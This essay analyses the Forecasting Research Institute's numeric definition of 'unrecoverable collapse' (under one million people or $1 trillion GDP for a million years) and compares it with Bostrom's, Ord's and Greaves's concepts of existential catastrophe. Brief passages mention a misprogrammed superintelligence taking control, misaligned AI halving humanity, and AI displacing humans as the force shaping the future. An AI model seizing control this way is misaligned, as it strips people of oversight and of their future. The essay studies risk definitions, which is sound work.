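# Defining unrecoverable collapse in AI risk scenarios

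## The definition and the ideas behind it

In research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), unrecoverable collapse is a fall of human civilization in which people survive but never rebuild what they lost. Researchers usually class it, along with human extinction, as an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers first described such a collapse in words, and in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, defined it in numbers.

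FRI defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if world GDP (the value of everything the world economy produces) is below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, fewer than one million humans are alive, or both. The condition must begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

The definition comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which FRI published in March 2024. They wrote the definition for a study in April and May 2023, in which 22 forecasters considered whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half of the forecasters were skeptical of AI risk and half were concerned about it.

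Extinction, GDP under $1 trillion and a population under one million are alternatives, so only one of them is needed. A populous but very poor world could meet the definition, and so could a rich one with very few people, provided that the low output or low population lasted. The year 2100 limits only the start of a collapse, so one that began in 2099 would count if it lasted the full million years.

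An appendix sets out the resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether a forecast event has happened. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, believe that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI after 2022. Half of the panel work on present-day health and well-being and half on humanity's long-run future, presumably so that neither outlook decides alone. No AI system has to intend the result or act on its own. A war fought with weapons that people could not have designed without AI would qualify if the panel believed that the collapse would not have happened without those developments.

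The criteria also define who counts as human. A biological creature qualifies if an unbroken chain of live births links it to the humans of 2022, if it could have fertile offspring with them, or if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*. The detail matters because a species can change over a million years. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if our descendants evolved into a new species, that alone would be no cause for concern. FRI would still count them as human because of the unbroken chain of births. FRI also makes an exception for a world in which all humans choose to become digital entities. That would not be an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans remained.

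### The older idea: lost potential

The idea that FRI tried to make measurable goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local group or all of humanity. Intensity is either "endurable", where the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", where the event annihilates or permanently cripples them. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom defines them as risks whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

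A global catastrophe, by contrast, can be endurable. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade. Humanity could eventually recover from either, though both would be horrible, and he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The two categories differ in permanence. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and the survivors rebuilt over centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

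Thresholds for global catastrophe therefore tend to differ from FRI's. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom's later work on the possibility that a future invention might devastate civilization, in which one mark of devastation is a fall in world GDP of more than 50% for more than a decade. That drop is far smaller than the one in FRI's GDP clause, and the period is a decade rather than a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their forecasters a question of this kind, whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The answer doesn't depend on what the survivors do afterward.

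Existential catastrophes take several forms, and Bostrom divided them into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity never reaches "posthumanity", Bostrom's name for a stage of development far beyond the present one.
- **Shrieks:** humanity or its successors do reach that stage, but realize only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
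- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, slowly and irrevocably, until the things we value have all but disappeared.

In a paper of 2013 he gave his classes plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

Bostrom argues that if modern civilization fell, we can't be sure it would rise again, because we may already have used up the easily available resources that a primitive society would need to rebuild. If that society survived but never regained current levels of technology, the result would be a crunch. However, he thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate thinking at the time.

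The philosopher Toby Ord gave collapse more prominence. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) classifies existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). For Ord, the fall of civilization qualifies only if civilization cannot recover. The book's introduction refers to a "truly unrecoverable collapse" of civilization across the globe. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

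Ord defines existential catastrophe in general as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 definition, because extinction also destroys potential and so needs no separate mention. But she finds the word "potential" hard to pin down. If it means the best future still possible, then a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves humanity's potential intact, because the best future remains possible, though unlikely. Yet most people would want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

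Her remedy is to work with expected value, the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from extinction,

where "extinction" means that humanity dies out immediately but painlessly, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. Extinction thus serves as the yardstick, and a collapse qualifies if it is nearly as bad. She concedes that the yardstick is only useful if early extinction would indeed be enormously bad, which some ethical views deny.

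FRI's definition differs from this in two respects. It doesn't refer to value, and it depends on how long a collapse actually lasts, whereas Greaves's preferred account depends on the prospects the collapse leaves. If a disaster left its survivors almost no chance of rebuilding, it could be an existential catastrophe on her account from the day it happened. If they nevertheless rebuilt after 900,000 years, it would not meet FRI's definition.

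### Four things that can collapse

"Collapse" can refer to several separate losses, so a definition also has to specify which it means. Population can fall, and so can output, the total of goods and services that people produce. States can break down, so that nobody collects taxes or enforces the law. People can also lose technology, meaning the knowledge, tools and supply chains that earlier generations used to make things. These losses often occur together, and each can cause the others.

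The Black Death shows how much these measures of collapse can differ. It was one of the worst collapses on record when measured by population, but hardly a collapse when measured by states or technology. Between 1347 and 1351, the plague killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people. Total output fell because fewer people worked the land, but in England output per person rose afterward because the survivors had more land each and could ask for higher wages. The English state kept working. The crown issued an ordinance in 1349 and Parliament passed a statute in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, and the war with France went on. Europeans also kept their technology, and about a century later Gutenberg was printing in Mainz.

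FRI's two clauses concern population and output, and neither mentions states or technology. A world in which every government had dissolved would therefore not qualify as long as enough people went on living, working and trading. The older idea does refer to technology. For Bostrom, whether a collapse leads to a crunch depends on whether the survivors ever get back to current technological levels. Greaves gives a similar example, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller humanity living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Output can stand in for technology to some degree, since a society without machines produces little per person. But world GDP also depends on the number of people. A large population with simple tools may produce as much in total as a small one with advanced tools, so world GDP could return above $1 trillion without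 a return to industry.

### What FRI's wording keeps and drops

FRI's bibliography lists neither Bostrom nor Ord, but Ord also uses the phrase "unrecoverable collapse", and the definition covers roughly the first two of his three outcomes. It matches Bostrom's classes less closely, because his crunches include worlds that never collapse.

| Outcome | Bostrom's class (2002) | Ord's class | Meets FRI's definition? |
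|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | Bang | Extinction | Yes, if before 2100 |
| Civilization falls and never returns | Crunch | Unrecoverable collapse | Yes, if people or output stay below the threshold |
| Civilization stands, but technology stops advancing for good | Crunch | Dystopia, if life in it is bad enough | No |
| Advanced technology arrives but realizes little of what is good | Shriek | Dystopia, if little value remains | Only if people or output stay below the threshold |
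| An advanced civilization slowly loses what we value | Whimper | Dystopia, in the end | No, unless it also leads to extinction or collapse in time |

The third row covers more scenarios than it may seem to. Among the possible causes of a crunch, Bostrom lists a world government that halts progress and prevents revolt through surveillance or mind control, and the possibility that the next technologies are too difficult for us. In either case, billions of people might live in a productive economy indefinitely, and their world would be far from FRI's thresholds. Greaves's example of a climate so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of human history would also fall outside the thresholds, unless "far fewer" means under a million or their output falls below $1 trillion.

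The part of FRI's definition that goes beyond extinction is an awkward fit for AI, because it covers the crunches, the class in which AI is least prominent in Bostrom's paper, and leaves out most of the shrieks, the class in which an AI takes control and people live on. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) among the bangs, where it annihilates humankind, and again among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. He judged the shrieks to have substantial probability. He names no such scenario among the crunches, though AI could lead to one indirectly, for instance through a war or an engineered pandemic.

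In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, one of the concerned participants lowered a forecast partly by moving probability across this line, from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", as Rosenberg and colleagues report. When FRI announced the results online, a commenter found the report's focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading, and guessed that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone who holds such a view could give a low answer to FRI's question and still be very worried about AI.

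FRI kept these outcomes out of the headline definition but asked about them separately. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. They also ran a survey on the next thousand years that included a halving of the human population through misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10.

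The definition leaves out dystopias for a good reason. Bostrom remarks that we cannot tell which scenarios count as shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Two forecasters may agree on every fact about a future under AI control and still disagree on whether it is a dystopia. Their probabilities would then differ because their values differ, and comparing those probabilities would not show whether they disagree about AI. A definition based on counts of people and dollars avoids this problem.

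Greaves calls a definition that uses no evaluative concepts "purely descriptive". In September 2023 she wrote that no existing definition of existential catastrophe was of this kind, apart from those that cover only extinction, which she considers too narrow. FRI's definition, published six months later, is purely descriptive and includes collapse. Greaves also cautions that anyone who replaces a value judgment with a description relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter in practice, and others may think the description misses the important ones. She accepts that a narrower concept can help to focus attention, but doubts that there is a strong case for removing evaluative terms altogether.

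The description can also include too much. Suppose AI systems replaced humanity and were at least as intelligent and as capable of well-being as we are. Greaves argues that from an impartial point of view this need not be a catastrophe. Under FRI's definition it would be one, because humans would be extinct, unless they had all chosen to become digital themselves. FRI's definition therefore only partly overlaps with the philosophers' concept, since it leaves out dystopias that they include and covers some successions that they might accept.

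It is still unclear whether the definition's conditions for collapse (one million people, $1 trillion and a million years) capture what Bostrom and Ord had in mind, a civilization that falls and cannot return. It is also unclear whether a world that meets those conditions would be as great a loss as extinction. FRI combines the two outcomes in a single probability.

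## One million people and one trillion dollars

In 2022 the world had about 8 billion people and produced about $100 trillion of goods and services at market exchange rates. FRI's thresholds of one million people and $1 trillion of GDP are therefore about 1 in 8,000 people and 1% of output. One million people is slightly more than the population of Fiji, and $1 trillion is about what the Netherlands produced that year.

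The population threshold is far more extreme than the GDP threshold. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million survivors, eight times the population threshold. If output per person stayed at the 2022 average of about $12,500, world GDP would drop below $1 trillion once the population fell below 80 million. At a population of one million, GDP would be $12.5 billion, one-eightieth of the GDP threshold.

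It is unclear why the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose these two figures. The report by Rosenberg and colleagues gives no reason beside the definition, in its resolution criteria or in its list of limitations, and the announcement, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, states the definition in a footnote without comment. Josh Rosenberg, the report's first author, gave some background in an Effective Altruism Forum comment, collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. The team first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after interviewing experts they struggled to write satisfying resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia and, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that some key people on the concerned side agreed to the final definition. This explains why FRI chose countable outcomes, but not why it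 set the thresholds at a million people and a trillion dollars. It may have chosen them mostly because they are round numbers.

### When the world last stood at each level

Estimates of prehistoric population suggest that humans numbered one million long before farming began. Researchers base many of these estimates on the area that hunter-gatherers occupied and the density at which more recent hunter-gatherers have lived. The economist Michael Kremer compiled estimates of this kind in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He gives about 125,000 humans and human ancestors a million years ago, one million around 300,000 BC, a little over 3 million in 25,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, shortly before the first farming. Genetic studies often suggest lower numbers for much of that time, in which case the population may have passed one million only some tens of thousands of years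 ago.

Our ancestors therefore probably met the population threshold for at least a million years. The genus *Homo* is more than two million years old, and Kremer's figures put its population below one million until about 300,000 years ago.

The world economy passed its threshold much more recently. Most estimates of world GDP in earlier centuries go back to the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work others have continued as the Maddison Project. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) covers 169 countries up to 2022, but its regional estimates start only in 1820. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) joins three datasets to go back to the year 1. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward, extends them back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's growth rates, and covers the earlier centuries with growth rates from Maddison's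 own last database. The results are in international dollars at 2021 prices. An international dollar buys in any country what one US dollar would buy in the United States.

The economist Wim Naudé cites an Our World in Data estimate of about $871 billion for world output in 1700 (Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*). If that is in 2021 prices, as the current series is, it equals roughly $930 billion in 2022 dollars after adjusting for US inflation, and the world economy would have passed $1 trillion within a few decades. Figures from Human Progress give a similar date. They put world output at $430 billion in 1500 and $1.2 trillion in 1820, in 2011 international dollars, or about $560 billion and $1.6 trillion in 2022 dollars. If growth between the two dates was steady, output crossed $1 trillion around 1680.

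A date around 1700 is therefore reasonable but imprecise. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, stress how much historical income estimates depend on the benchmark, the year whose prices researchers use to compare countries. Growth was also so slow that small errors in the estimates can move the date by decades. At 0.3% a year, an estimate that is 20% too high puts the crossing about sixty years too early.

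With that caution, the GDP threshold is roughly the size of the world economy at the end of the seventeenth century. World output was below it when the Roman Empire, Song China and Mughal India were at their height. Naudé also argues that the Industrial Revolution started in 1700. He looks for the level of output above which the GDP figures follow a power law, in which a few very large values account for most of the total, and finds that the best fit starts at the value for 1700. If he were right, FRI's threshold would almost exactly match world output when industrial growth began, and "under $1 trillion" would be a good proxy for "before industry".

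I would not put much weight on the match. Maddison's world totals exist for only a handful of dates before 1820, so few other years were available to the method, and Naudé calls the analysis rather simple. World output was already about $1.6 trillion in 1820, when steam power was still rare outside Britain. The GDP clause would therefore cover a world permanently like that of 1650 but not one permanently like that of 1820, although both were overwhelmingly agrarian.

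### How the two clauses fit together

The clauses are connected, because

world GDP = population × income per person.

A world meets the GDP threshold whenever that product is below $1 trillion. For any given income per person, one can therefore divide $1 trillion by the income to find the population below which the world qualifies:

| Income per person (2022 dollars) | Where people have earned it | Population at which world GDP is $1 trillion |
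|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Close to subsistence | 1 billion |
| $1,500 | World average around 1700 to 1820 | About 670 million |
| $12,500 | World average in 2022 | 80 million |
| $77,000 | United States in 2022 | About 13 million |
| $1,000,000 | No country so far | 1 million |

The two clauses meet in the last row. A world of just under one million people falls outside the GDP clause only if its average income exceeds $1 million, and that threshold rises as the population shrinks, reaching $2 million for 500,000 people. The GDP clause already covers any poorer world with fewer than a million people, so the population clause adds nothing there.

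So the GDP clause decides nearly every case. The population clause matters only when fewer than a million people produce at least $1 trillion a year, which is more than $1 million each. Suppose that 500,000 people live off automated farms, mines and factories that produce $5 trillion a year. That is $10 million per person, but their world would still meet the definition if the population stayed below a million. Even Luxembourg, among the richest countries in 2022, had an income per person of only about an eighth of $1 million. But growth of 2% a year would raise income per person in the United States from its 2022 level to $1 million in about 130 years. Such a high income is less strange than so few people having such a large economy. Half a million people could hardly run it themselves, so machines would have to do almost everything, and it would then matter whether the output of AI systems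 counts as GDP.

The table's middle rows show that a world can meet the GDP clause without its people being poor. A world of 75 million people with the average income of 2022 would have electricity, hospitals and universities, and an output of about $940 billion. Twelve million people living as Americans did in 2022 would produce about the same. If either world stayed that size, it would count as a collapse, even if it had lost no technology. The clause allows for this possibility, though one might doubt that a modern society would stay so small for so long.

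Lasting extinction also meets both clauses, because it leaves no people and no human output. Rosenberg and colleagues give a rule for GDP after extinction in a different question from the same study, which asked whether world GDP would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If humanity died out, forecasters were to imagine one remaining human of working age who makes one product of minimal value each year. Under that rule, GDP would be just above zero, far below $1 trillion.

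FRI's separate line for extinction is therefore almost redundant. It matters only if extinction is temporary, for instance if machines recreated humans from stored embryos ten thousand years later. Under FRI's wording, that extinction would still be an existential catastrophe, even though neither clause would have held for a million years.

There is also a small gap between the clauses, because each has its own million-year requirement and time spent under one does not count toward the other. The world could have a few hundred thousand people and a very rich economy for half a million years, then a large, poor population for another half a million. It would have been below one threshold or the other throughout, but it would not qualify. This hardly matters to a forecast, since such a sequence is very unlikely.

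### Nine hundred million farmers

The word "collapse" fits least well when the world is populous but poor. If 900 million people lived by subsistence farming and each produced $1,000 worth of goods per year, world GDP would be $900 billion. If that continued for a million years, it would be an unrecoverable collapse in FRI's sense.

An income of $1,000 is low but realistic. Maddison treated $400 a year in 1990 prices, or about $900 in 2022 dollars, as roughly the least a society could subsist on. The World Bank's extreme poverty line, raised in 2025 to $3 a day in 2021 prices, is about $1,100 a year. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* gives average incomes below $1,000 a year, in 2011 prices, for the poorest countries today. The farmers in the example would live much as most people did before 1800.

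With 900 million people, this collapsed world would also have more people than the real world had at any time before about the end of the eighteenth century. If people lived 35 years on average and the population held steady, about 26 million would be born every year, or some 26 trillion in a million years. Demographers estimate that a little under 120 billion people have been born so far. How good these future lives would be and how much they should count are separate questions.

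The example is also close to the threshold. If each farmer produced $1,112 instead of $1,000, world GDP would exceed $1 trillion. A slightly better plow, a run of good harvests, or another 101 million farmers at the old income might be enough. The farmers would barely notice the change, and it would be little evidence of whether civilization had recovered. Any numerical threshold has borderline cases, but this one falls in the middle of the range in which agrarian societies have actually lived, so it separates very similar worlds.

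The result can be defended, because a world that stays at subsistence level for a million years has lost modern medicine, science and any prospect of something better. That is close to what Bostrom meant by a crunch and Ord by an unrecoverable collapse. But their accounts don't depend on the number of farmers, so a world of 1.2 billion such farmers should count too. Under FRI's definition it does not, because its GDP is $1.2 trillion.

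### Survival of the species and survival of knowledge

One million people is far more than the minimum viable population that conservation biologists estimate for most species, which is in the thousands. The term means the smallest population that has a given chance of surviving for a given time, for example a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. In 2003 David Reed and colleagues modeled 102 vertebrate species and arrived at an average of about 7,000 adults. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled three decades of published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals. Curtis Flather and colleagues objected in 2011 that the estimates vary too much, even within a single species, to support any universal number. Their objection is a good reason to be cautious about applying the median to humans, but one million is about 240 times that median.

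A better-known guideline, the 50/500 rule, deals only with genetics. The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed it in 1980. It refers to the effective population size, which is the number of breeding adults in an idealized population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. In each generation, chance removes a share of the variation equal to

1 ÷ (2 × effective population size).

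A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its genetic variation per generation, a rate that animal breeders had found tolerable in the short run. At an effective size of 500, the loss is 0.1%. Franklin calculated that new mutations would then replace variation about as fast as chance removed it, so the population could keep adapting indefinitely.

Later work has mostly raised the numbers. In 1995 Russell Lande suggested 5,000 in place of 500, arguing that many new mutations are harmful and do not help a population adapt. In 2014 Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook recommended doubling both original figures, to 100 and 1,000. Effective size is smaller than the number of living individuals, because some are too young or too old to breed and some have many more offspring than others. In wild animals it is often only a tenth to a fifth of the total. If the same held for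 humans, even Lande's figure would require no more than 50,000 people, a twentieth of FRI's threshold. A million survivors split into a thousand isolated groups would be far more vulnerable than a million in contact with each other.

A study of human genomes, if it is right, would make the margin look larger still. In August 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* that our ancestors had almost died out. They analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people and counted how many genetic variants occur in only one person, in two, in three and so on. A population's past size affects these counts, so they searched for the population history that fit them best. In that history, the number of breeding individuals fell from roughly 100,000 to about 1,280 around 930,000 years ago and stayed that low for some 117,000 years. If so, our ancestors' breeding population was about a thousandth of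 FRI's population threshold for more than a tenth of the time its definition requires.

The finding is in serious doubt. Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer, who discussed it in the same journal, pointed to archaeological sites outside Africa from that period and argued that any crash cannot have hit every human population. Genomes record only people who left descendants, so 1,280 was not an estimate of everyone alive. Geneticists have also questioned whether the crash happened at all. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded in 2025 that it was probably a statistical artifact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found the evidence for it insufficient. I think it is sensible to set the study aside, since the general estimates of how many people the species needs are already far below a million.

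The survival of knowledge is another matter, since a population that is large enough to have healthy children may be too small to keep up all of its skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a simple model of this in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than their model, and more people means more chances that someone will. The average skill then changes from one generation to the next by

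−α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the results vary. Skill declines whenever *N* is below a critical size, which depends on the ratio of α to β. If the ratio is 10, the critical size is about 12,000 people. If it is 14, for a skill that is harder to copy, it is about 675,000. Each further step in the ratio multiplies the necessary population by 2.7, so a society that shrinks loses its most difficult skills first.

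Henrich's example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. Over the following millennia, its people stopped making bone tools and, it seems, fitted clothing, and they stopped eating fish. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues found little sound evidence that population size explains how complex a society's tools are. The Tasmanians may have dropped things they no longer needed. The model also leaves out writing, which can preserve at least part of a skill after the people who practiced it are gone.

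Even without the model, it is clear that one million people could not sustain all of modern technology. In 2022 the world had just over a thousand full-time researchers per million people, across all fields. The chipmaker TSMC alone employed more than 70,000 people and relied on thousands of suppliers for its machines and chemicals. One million survivors could not fill all these roles, let alone grow food and raise children. They might keep a good deal of medicine, metalworking and basic engineering, especially if libraries survived. Whether their descendants could rebuild the rest is a question about recovery, but in the meantime they would be much poorer than people were in 2022.

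One million people is therefore an odd threshold. It is far more than the species needs to survive, and almost certainly far fewer than an industrial economy like ours needs unless machines do the work. A society of that size would normally be poor enough to meet the GDP clause by a wide margin.

### What counts as a trillion dollars

Much depends on the GDP clause, but "2022 dollars" specifies only the year, not how to measure GDP in a collapsed world. Economists can convert countries' output into dollars at market exchange rates or at rates that adjust for purchasing power, as international dollars do. World GDP in 2022 was about $100 trillion by the first method and more than $150 trillion by the second. The gap is largest in poor countries, where food, rent and haircuts are cheap and a dollar exchanged at the market rate may buy about three times as much as in the United States.

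This makes a large difference in the example of the subsistence farmers. Suppose their $1,000 a year is the value of their crops, cloth and tools at US prices. At the prices of a poor country in 2022, converted at the market rate, the same goods would be worth perhaps $330. World GDP would be about $300 billion instead of $900 billion, and the world could hold three billion such farmers before it reached $1 trillion. The historical comparison would also change. If the threshold stands for $3 trillion of purchasing power, the world passed it around 1870, according to figures from Human Progress, when railways and the telegraph were already in use.

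FRI does not state which method it had in mind for the GDP clause. In the question about 15% growth, Rosenberg and colleagues refer to a World Bank series in constant 2015 US dollars, which uses market rates and gives a world GDP of $84.6 trillion in 2019. If the GDP clause also uses market rates, it covers many more agrarian worlds than the simple arithmetic suggests. In one way this would suit its purpose, because a threshold at three billion farmers would include almost any world that had gone back to farming without machines or synthetic fertilizer. But no market exchange rate would exist between a collapsed world and the United States of 2022, so somebody would have to choose a set of old prices, and the answer would depend on whose prices they chose.

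A smaller problem is that GDP leaves out some unpaid work. The international rules for national accounts count food that a family grows and eats itself, so a world of subsistence farmers does not have a GDP of zero. However, the rules exclude unpaid household services such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that unpaid care work would be worth about 9% of world GDP if it were paid at the minimum wage. Adding 9% to the farmers' $900 billion gives $981 billion, which is still under the threshold, but adding 12% would take them over it. The true share could easily be that high in a society where people buy almost no services.

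The hardest problem is measuring output in "2022 dollars" over a million years. To compare output across time, statisticians adjust for inflation, which requires them to decide how much of a price change reflects a better product. Their estimates can be badly wrong even over much shorter periods. William Nordhaus estimated in 1996 that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand, because they missed the improvement from candles to electric lamps. A commission of economists under Michael Boskin concluded in the same year that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year.

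Small errors become enormous over the period that FRI specifies. National statisticians usually compare each year with the one before and link the results into a chain. If each link were wrong by 0.001% in the same direction, GDP after a million years would be wrong by a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total error below a factor of three, the yearly bias would have to be no more than about one part in a million, which is far smaller than any statistical office can achieve.

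One way around this is to skip the chain and value each year's goods directly at 2022 prices. This would work tolerably well for the subsistence farmers, since grain, cloth, bricks and iron tools all had prices in 2022 and forecasters can picture such an economy fairly easily. It would work badly for a few hundred thousand people in an automated economy, who after several thousand years might consume almost nothing that anyone sold in 2022. GDP would then mean very little, but the population clause would still apply because it requires only a count of people.

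## The million-year condition and the chance of recovery

FRI considers a collapse unrecoverable only if low output or a low population lasts continuously for at least a million years. If civilization fell in 2090, for example, world GDP would have to stay under $1 trillion every year until 1,002,090. A single year above that threshold would end the period, even if output dropped again the next year. A new collapse would qualify only if it also began before 2100.

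A brief recovery is therefore enough to break the million-year condition. Suppose a poor farming world had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a run of good harvests that lifted it above the threshold. Its chance of going a million years without such a run would be about 1 in 22,000.

The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book on our duties to future generations, put the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years ago. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and steam-powered industry less than 300 years ago. A million years is more than three times the age of our species, some 80 times the age of farming and more than 3,000 times the age of steam-powered industry.

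Many mammal species don't last a million years either. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil studies that find 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million mammal species per year, which implies an average species lifetime of about 560,000 to 2.5 million years. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the usual benchmark for all species, one extinction per million species per year, is too high. Among our relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

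A species can also disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another one, so extinction rates inferred from these lifetimes overstate how often a line of descent dies out. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, expect our descendants to become a different species over long periods, though FRI would still count them as human.

The closest precedent for a million years without much progress is the era of the stone hand ax. *Homo erectus* was making hand axes about 1.7 million years ago, and early humans were still making similar ones a few hundred thousand years ago. But most of those toolmakers had smaller brains than ours, and they had no ruins or libraries from an earlier civilization to learn from.

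### The race between recovery and extinction

A collapse can end in recovery or in extinction, and only recovery stops the count. Let *h* be the hazard rate for recovery, the chance per year that the world gets back above the threshold if it has not done so yet. Let *e* be the hazard rate for extinction. If both rates stay constant, the chance that a collapse counts as unrecoverable after *T* years follows in three steps:

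1. The chance that neither event has happened after *T* years is exp(−(*e* + *h*)*T*), where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*.
2. Whenever one of the two events does happen, it is extinction with probability *e*/(*e* + *h*). The chance that humanity dies out within *T* years, without recovering first, is therefore *e*/(*e* + *h*) × [1 − exp(−(*e* + *h*)*T*)].
3. Both outcomes count, since an extinct humanity has no people and no output. Their sum is

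*e*/(*e* + *h*) + [*h*/(*e* + *h*)] × exp(−(*e* + *h*)*T*).

If recovery takes 1,000 years on average, *h* is 0.001. With an extinction rate of one in a million per year and *T* at a million years, the first term is 0.1%. The second term is about 10⁻⁴³⁵, which is zero for any practical purpose. The table gives the total for slower recoveries and for a higher extinction rate:

| Average time to recovery | Extinction rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 per year |
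|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 years | 9% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 years | 57% | 92% |

Population growth gives a rough idea of which rows are realistic. At the average income in about the year 1700, about 670 million people would produce $1 trillion. A million survivors would reach that number in about 1,300 years if their population grew by 0.5% a year. At 0.04% a year, roughly the average between the start of farming and 1700, it would take them about 16,000 years. The first two rows are therefore a reasonable starting point, as long as nothing prevents growth altogether.

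In those two rows, humanity dies out without recovering in almost every collapse that qualifies. The chance that people live below the threshold for the whole million years is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Under these assumptions, "unrecoverable collapse" would usually mean that people live in poor villages for some thousands of years and then die out.

The exact number of years also matters little unless recovery is likely to take 100,000 years or more. If recovery takes 10,000 years on average, shortening the condition from a million years to 100,000 changes the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

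### How high the extinction rate might be

The rate of 1 in 87,000 comes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who studied the risk of human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and disease. Humans have never gone extinct, so they worked from how long our species has survived. At a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−μ*t*). If the rate were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of the species. If it were 1 in 14,000, they would have had less than one chance in a million. For the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival is 1 in 870,000.

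These three numbers are upper bounds, the highest rates at which our survival would not be surprising. The true rate could be far lower. Using 1 in 87,000 in the formula is therefore pessimistic for a healthy population that faces only natural risks. One in a million is a better central figure, since it is close to what the lifetimes of hominin species suggest.

Our long record of survival could be misleading, because we could not have observed our own extinction. If scientists can only appear after a species has lasted a very long time, then every species with scientists will have a long record, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias with several models of how long a species takes to produce observers. In the simplest model, the bias raised their upper bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, because under a high extinction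 rate most species that survived to produce observers would have done so quickly and would have short records. The bias is severe only if early observers are practically impossible, which the researchers consider implausible.

Humanity could face higher rates than these after a collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that humans are safer than a typical mammal because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Survivors of a catastrophe might lack the first two advantages. The upper bounds also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and survivors might face radioactive fallout, engineered diseases or a climate no earlier humans experienced.

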